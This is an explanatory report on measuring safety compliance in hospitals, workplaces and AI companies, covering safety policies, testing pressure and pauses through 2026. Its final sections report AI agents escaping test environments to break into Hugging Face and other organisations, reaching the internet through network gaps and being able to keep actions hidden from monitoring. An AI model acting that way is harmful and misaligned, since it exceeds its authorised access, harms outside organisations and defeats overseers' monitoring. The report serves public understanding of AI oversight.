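Most hospitals that measure hand washing send someone to watch, which changes the behavior being measured. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where human observers recorded 64.7% compliance. Sensors running at the same time recorded 70.6%, so the two methods roughly agreed. When the sensors ran around the clock with no observer present, compliance was 40.3%. The observers' figure therefore overstated ordinary compliance by about 60%. The sensors covered only two rooms of one private hospital, and round-the-clock monitoring included hours that the observers did not cover, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

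Permanent electronic monitoring can raise real compliance, but the gain may not last. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2019) found that hand-washing compliance rose when hospitals began tracking individuals, then gradually declined. In units that later stopped the tracking, it fell below its original level. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Some staff may have come to wash their hands because they were being tracked, and lost the habit when the tracking stopped. Hospitals may also have stopped monitoring for reasons that themselves affected hand washing, such as a change of management.

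*Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* notes that many hospitals have no such system because of its price. The hospital in that study used neither observers nor sensors between 2022 and 2024. It recorded how much hand rub it bought but did not analyse the records or show them to staff.

### The surgical checklist

A surgical team using the World Health Organization's checklist pauses at set points to confirm 19 items, such as the patient's identity and the operation planned. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital before and after it introduced the checklist, so other improvements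 could have contributed to the change.

Within a few years thousands of hospitals were using the checklist. Starting in July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with 106,000 afterwards. Deaths within 30 days or during the hospital stay went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. In children's operations, complications stayed at about 4.1%. Yet the hospitals reported using a checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that.

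The study was large enough to rule out anything close to a halving of deaths. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible. If the small observed fall was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

#### Whether teams really used it

The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted the hospitals' compliance figures. He had good reason to, since Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, where teams completed all of it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because teams have least time for a checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to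 die anyway.

The Ontario result can be compared with the results expected at different levels of actual use. This comparison assumes that the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight-hospital study, when a team uses it properly, and has no effect otherwise.

| Operations with proper use | Expected fall in deaths | Consistent with Ontario's result? |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, as the hospitals reported | 46% | No |
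| 39%, as at the Dutch hospital | 18% | Barely |
| 18% | 8% | Yes, close to the fall observed |

On these assumptions, either the Ontario hospitals reported checklists that many teams had not properly carried out, or the checklist prevents fewer deaths there than the earlier study's 47% estimate suggested. Anyone who scores AI companies on their safety promises faces the same uncertainty if the companies supply the evidence.

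#### Whether it needs willing users

Teams might also complete every item on the checklist and gain little. Urbach suggested in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* that a compulsory checklist may achieve less than one that motivated staff adopt for themselves. Leape told Newsday that adapting the list locally builds teamwork, which he thought made the real difference. Most of the other studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, but the province required no formal team training.

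One result counts against this explanation. The hospitals that adopted the checklist early were presumably the most enthusiastic, but their patients did no better than those at hospitals that waited until the deadline was close.

#### Whether it works as well as people thought

Staff in the eight-hospital study may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching. Hospitals whose results improve are also more likely to publish them. By 2014, no randomised trial had tested the checklist. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since about 60% of the operations did not involve an overnight stay.

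The Ontario data cannot show which explanation is right, because deaths depend on both how well a measure works and how often people use it. If teams were skipping the checklist, hospitals should send auditors into operating rooms, but if the checklist does little even when teams use it, the auditors' time would be better spent elsewhere.

### Injuries when profits or cash are short

The effect of budget pressure on safety is harder to isolate than that of fatigue, because bad management may cause both financial losses and injuries. To address this problem, Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used stock market analysts' published profit forecasts. A manager whose company is about to narrowly miss a forecast can make up the difference by working staff harder or spending less on things such as training and maintenance.

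The study covered 868 American firms from 2002 to 2011. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met the forecast or just beat it, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, a difference of about 12%. Heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending accompanied the extra injuries. If poor management alone were to blame, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries.

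The study cannot prove that managers traded safety for profit, because firms that just meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the data do not record. Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts. Both results could be true, since analysts' forecasts put pressure on managers, while their scrutiny makes neglect easier to notice.

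Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied firms that were short of cash, using 43,721 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 2,251 firms. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 cents for each dollar of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher. Injuries were not linked in this way to debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

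Cohn and Wardlaw did not consider this strong evidence of cause and effect, so they looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A temporary tax cut in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis that began in 2007 hit companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Across the three events, injuries tended to fall when a firm had more cash and rise when it had less. A typical increase in cash flow implied 8% to 12% fewer injuries.

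Each event alone could have other explanations. The affected firms already differed from the rest, and the oil comparison covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 firms. But a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated situations. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds the pattern in a fourth, with injuries rising when lenders intervene because a firm has broken the terms of a loan.

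These cuts may hurt shareholders too. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms with more injuries were worth less, although other factors could explain the link. A firm that badly needs cash this year may still put off safety spending that would pay for itself over five years.

More money does not always make work safer. When the price of a metal rises, a mine can afford more safety equipment, but each hour it stops for repairs also costs more in lost output. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that price rises in American metal mining led to substantially more injuries and more violations of safety rules, while events that brought in cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries. The evidence comes from one industry, but it suggests that a rich organisation may still skip a precaution if the delay would cost it enough.

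### Random inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let researchers avoid two errors in measuring the effect of inspections. Inspectors usually visit workplaces after accidents or complaints, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, which would make inspections look effective.

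*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that a government agency had randomly picked for safety inspections with 409 similar ones it had not picked. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% (confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained why the researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep better logs, so its recorded injuries can rise while its workers become safer. Reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records.

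The study found no sign that inspections hurt business, but its estimates for sales were imprecise. At the 95% confidence level, the results rule out a loss of more than 0.5% of jobs or 2% of payroll, but sales could have fallen by as much as 8.4%. The main weakness is that the researchers did not have the list from which California drew its random sample, so they had to find similar firms for comparison themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate, although Levine had likened the study to a clinical trial.

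A federal programme later provided a better test, because the researchers knew which workplaces had entered its inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 of those workplaces. Over four years, the ones chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others in later years.

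In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a published analysis of the same programme, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The 3% figure deserves more weight as a test of whether inspections work, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. The 9% figure is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it depends more on how they adjusted for missed and late inspections.

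*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces on either side of the injury rate at which OSHA targeted them for inspection. The number of more serious injury cases fell in the year after the inspection cycle but not later, and mostly in manufacturing. Together, the studies suggest that a single inspection has a small benefit that may fade. None measures how much the possibility of an inspection improves safety at other workplaces, which could be the larger effect.

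OSHA also runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. As Levine told Congress, this is poor evidence that the programme works, because firms must have below-average rates to join and stay in. Members would therefore have lower rates even if joining did nothing.

### From frequent injuries to rare catastrophes

An organisation can learn from its injury rate only if injuries are common. About 41 of every 1,000 workers in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample were injured each year, so a firm with 1,000 workers would soon notice if the number doubled. Suppose that the same firm runs a plant with a one in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic explosion, and that budget cuts raise the chance to one in 100. The plant would still have a 90% chance of running for ten years without an explosion, and its managers would then probably conclude that the cuts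 had done no harm.

Tracking common injuries does not solve this problem, because most precautions against falls and cuts do not prevent explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from such accidents. The Center for Progressive Reform warns that inspectors who choose workplaces by injury rate miss firms whose hazards "have not yet caused grave harm."

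Some evidence suggests that financial pressure also affects rarer and deadlier accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies that found more serious accidents at airlines with lower profit margins, and more deaths at Chinese coal-mining firms with more debt. But they also cite a small study that found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. They suggest that firms short of money may cut spending that helps prevent injuries but that no rule requires, so inspectors would miss the cuts.

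These effects may differ in size for catastrophic hazards. A nurse decides dozens of times a shift whether to wash their hands, usually without thinking about it. Replacing a valve or waiving a launch rule is a deliberate decision that several people may review, so it can get more care, as it does in the Navy's submarine programme. However, a factory owner pays for some of the injuries through insurance premiums and lost work, while a developer that skips a precaution against a rare disaster may never pay anything.

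The method of counting precautions instead of waiting for harm does carry over to dangerous technologies. Dai and colleagues counted missed hand washes, not infections. NASA's thousands of waivers and the expired certifications on the Navy's destroyers were also on record before anyone died. A regulator can count overdue repairs and skipped tests at a plant that has never had an explosion, as long as the regulator doesn't rely on the plant's own figures.

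## What AI companies promised and what they did, 2023 to mid-2026

From 2023 to mid-2026, most of the evidence on whether AI companies took the precautions they had promised came from what the companies published about themselves. The promises were voluntary, although California, New York and the European Union later made some of the reporting a legal requirement.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models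 could and could not do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

The first seven signatories limited their promises to models more powerful than any then available. The White House created no way to check whether a company had kept its word.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such policies in early 2026, so at least four of the original signatories had none a year after the deadline.

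### One policy step by step

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company was to handle a new model as follows.

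1. Decide whether the model needs full testing. It does if it is a large enough advance on the last fully tested model, equivalent to a fourfold increase in computing power, or if six months of smaller improvements have accumulated.
2. Test a version without safety training, since an attacker might remove that training. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help.
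3. Judge the results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the model is clearly below the threshold. If the company cannot show that it is, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.
4. Strengthen the safeguards to a standard called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The company must show that people are very unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently, and that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5% to 10% of its staff.
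5. Check that the model does not need the next level of safeguards as well.
6. If the safeguards are not ready, use a stopgap that gives the same protection. If there is none, withdraw the model or, where the problem is theft, delete its weights. Pause the training of any equally capable model until the weights are secure.

The third step put the burden of proof on the company, whereas on the night before *Challenger*'s launch Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters were not ready. Anthropic followed the rule in May 2025. It could no longer show that a new model, Claude Opus 4, was below the weapons threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included *classifiers*, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block those about such weapons.

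But the chief executive, who was also responsible for the company's revenue, had a deciding vote. In the Navy's submarine programme, a manager who has to meet a delivery date cannot decide such matters alone.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new wording excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some colleagues had thought the standard covered such employees, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. His explanation is plausible, but it means that the company settled what the standard required only shortly before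 it had to meet it.

### Scores for keeping promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the original wording. They looked for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the item described.

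| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. That commitment had three items, and the average score of 17% equals about eight of the 48 points available across all companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest overall scores.

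A score of zero for protecting model weights is weak evidence of poor security, because a company with excellent protection would also score zero if it kept the details secret. A company could also score full marks by describing mediocre protection in detail. The companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and publishing too much could help a thief. Some of them also develop few models of their own.

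The high scores are uncertain too. A published description does not prove that staff follow it every day, as the Ontario hospitals' near-perfect checklist figures showed, or that the promise changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results anyway. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report within six months what they had done about each commitment, and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

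In late 2025, the research organisation SaferAI rated 12 companies' safety policies by comparing them with risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave all of them low marks. The ratings covered only what companies had put in writing, so a company could raise its rating with a stricter policy and then ignore it.

Much of the public evidence on whether companies followed their policies comes from their own admissions. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk. Outsiders could not check that judgement, but few other companies published a comparable list.

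### Less time to test

Reporters revealed more about schedule pressure than the companies did. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week that May and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had been given six months, and according to the report, testers had discovered some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can save a lot of time on questions with known answers, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought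 to test for. These accounts came mostly from unnamed people, but METR, an independent testing organisation, also wrote that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools.

Reports on safety tests sometimes came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety information on the model about three weeks later. It described the early release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Both companies had promised to report on their important models, and each used its own definition of which releases counted.

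A deadline can also make testing worse. Anthropic had required tests every three months, and found that this made its staff rush. After missing a deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also allowed a model to gain abilities for twice as long before the next required test.

### Permission to follow a rival

By 2025 the safety policies of three leading companies took their competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the decision, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google wrote that its use of the measures in its policy might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

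Anthropic had started from the opposite position, promising to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so (Anthropic, 2023). It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

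Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The company then weakened the promise twice.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Restrict release and further training | May lower safeguards if the rival has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
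| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead or its rivals are all careful | Strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

A clause of this kind makes sense if each company prefers to be careful as long as the others are, as in the version of the two-developer example that depended on trust. It works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing. But each company judged its rivals itself and had a commercial reason to judge them harshly. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model, several others can cite it as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

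### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same week as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The dispute probably did not cause the change, because Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards or stronger ones. Earlier versions would have required protection strong enough to stop a hostile state's spies at later thresholds, but the 2026 version only recommended it for the industry.

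Anthropic still promised to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor in building a highly capable model, defined as one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when all competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe, in which case Anthropic must match them. Anthropic also promised to try to copy any better safeguard that a rival had shown to be affordable, but it did not promise to delay a model to do so.

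Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company may change. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company's models are and why it has decided to continue. If the company believes the industry's overall risk is high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to its rivals, it must say what it knows about them and get its board's approval.

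Just over five weeks later, on 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. The Roadmap had therefore got work started, but neither goal required Anthropic to make a model or its weights any safer.

### Anthropic's reasons

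Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced version 3.0: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth, and one company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable spies was "currently not possible."

The first reason has good support. In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that its model was safe enough for the ordinary safeguards. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a grey zone. He had once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for people to prevent harm and clearly enough to alarm governments.

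The RAND quotation is weaker support because it concerns RAND's highest security level. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure the most dangerous models at roughly the level below. Even that would be very hard to reach quickly. Anthropic's leaders thought such models might arrive within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level in that time without a pause that could last years or something equally restrictive.

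He also said everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring a model to be over one of the old policy's later thresholds could do the company great damage, because the policy would then require it to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he wished it were not in that position.

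His account is unusual because he published it while still working for the company. It supports the change he was arguing for, and he has a financial interest in Anthropic's success through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. But the company's own notices support his account. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached another of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

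In that case, crossing the threshold would have added little burden, because Anthropic already had the required security and published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model anyway. The pressure Karnofsky described concerned the later thresholds, where the penalty was a halt and an honest answer mattered most. A heavy automatic penalty works badly when the people who would suffer it also decide whether it applies. Anthropic removed the penalty, but it could instead have let someone outside the company make the decision, as the FDA decides whether a vaccine has met its standard.

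### The critics

Many readers of the first policy had thought the promise to pause was binding. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. Another commenter said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on it.

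The texts partly support each side. From the beginning, Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. But it also said it expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting a test, and removing the promise to pause was not incremental. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

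Before version 3.0, a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic would probably not pause. When version 3.0 appeared, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance.

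Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They worried that the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that the company would abandon when it mattered. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Anthropic is required to bring in outside reviewers only when its report on a highly capable model omits important information. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request such a review at other times.

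### Measures that spread without a law

Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's own first policy, and that some companies now use classifiers against biological weapons. No law required this at the time, and lawmakers later drew on the policies. This is the best evidence for the "race to the top" that Amodei hoped for.

It is not clear how far Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt such policies. The British government was asking companies for them in the autumn of 2023, and Google published its own in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Governments had set a date for the summit and would notice which companies arrived without a policy, though they had passed no law requiring one.

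Karnofsky gives better evidence that a voluntary policy can change what a company does. To block dangerous questions reliably, Anthropic needed help from many departments, some with other priorities, and customers got annoyed when a classifier blocked a harmless request. He believes Anthropic would not have managed it without a public goal that its leaders supported. When someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

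Most of the measures that spread let companies keep releasing models. Anthropic said that it had met the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs". Karnofsky does not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Companies therefore seem to adopt precautions voluntarily when these require money and staff time, but not when they would make the company fall behind its competitors.

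### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

Whether one developer's pause makes the world more dangerous depends on how risky its rivals are and how long the pause lasts. Suppose that only the first developer to build a certain system can cause a disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 5% if a careful developer is first with unfinished safeguards and 10% if its rival is first. If both continue and are equally likely to be first, the total risk is 7.5%. If the careful developer drops out, the total rises to 10%. If it instead pauses to finish its safeguards and removes its own risk, the total is lower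 than 7.5% as long as it still has more than a one in four chance of being first. If the rival were no riskier than the careful developer, a pause could not raise the total.

The argument is therefore strong against a pause of several years, which would give up any chance of leading, and much weaker against one of a few weeks or months. Version 3.0 does not distinguish between them and commits Anthropic to neither when less careful rivals are close behind, although the company made clear in April 2026 that it remains free to pause. Williams and Freund suggest promises that would have been easier to keep and would not have depended on rivals, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability.

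A pause might also persuade governments to act. Williams and Freund think it would show that a company took the danger seriously, which a report admitting high risk while defending a release could not do. Karnofsky expects that people would see a pause as a false alarm as long as the evidence was inconclusive. By mid-2026 no leading company had publicly stopped training a model because of such a policy, so neither prediction had been tested.

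## Pauses and delays at AI companies since July 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training because their *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies stopped or delayed work again in the autumn. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay that it said was not caused by an incident.

### The July break-ins

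In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a system it believed to be isolated. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, found that it involved about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test. The attack ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

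On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. According to both companies, the models were trying to complete the task or raise their score, not following a longer plan.

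The companies later added safeguards that had apparently been missing. OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the agents automatically if nobody resolves the alert. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Disconnecting a test system from the internet is an old precaution, so the companies could have taken it before July.

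### What OpenAI stopped

| 2026 | What the company stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for coming products, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which began reaching customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its riskier environments | Several weeks | Other training; Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September |
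| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Service to customers |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Work on version 6.2 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Research with models it had already trained |

The August pauses mostly concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Both companies thought this training had contributed to the break-ins, because a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend.

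OpenAI's September pause followed the failure of a safeguard. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the company's network restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a Brazilian report, says the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had adopted an automatic stop as part of its response to the events of July, and had described it only weeks before it failed.

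During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI itself judged its protections good enough, without the independent certification that the Navy requires for its submarines.

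According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside reviewers, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, also reported on 22 October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it relied on, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

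OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company had planned to release it in October. By late November it had released version 6.2, according to *AI #196*, a newsletter by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Customers therefore waited at most two months longer than planned for a newer model.

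### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims of the delay were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

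Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

Anthropic adopted a rule to slow *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

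The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, or roughly one every six weeks. At this rate, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research a third of the time. A 60-day wait would be longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always have to use an older one. In either case, the loss is only the difference between the newest model and the one before it.

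The dates of those three models also show that Anthropic did not stop all training during its August pause. It finished at least one of them, and probably two, during or after the pause.

### What rivals released

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on the political website Freedom Bunker. But Google's AI laboratory had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as had SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Also in September, a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

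SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, during OpenAI's training pause, 9to5Mac reported. Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, the same week, according to the Hindustan Times. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns, but that he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

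### What the delays cost

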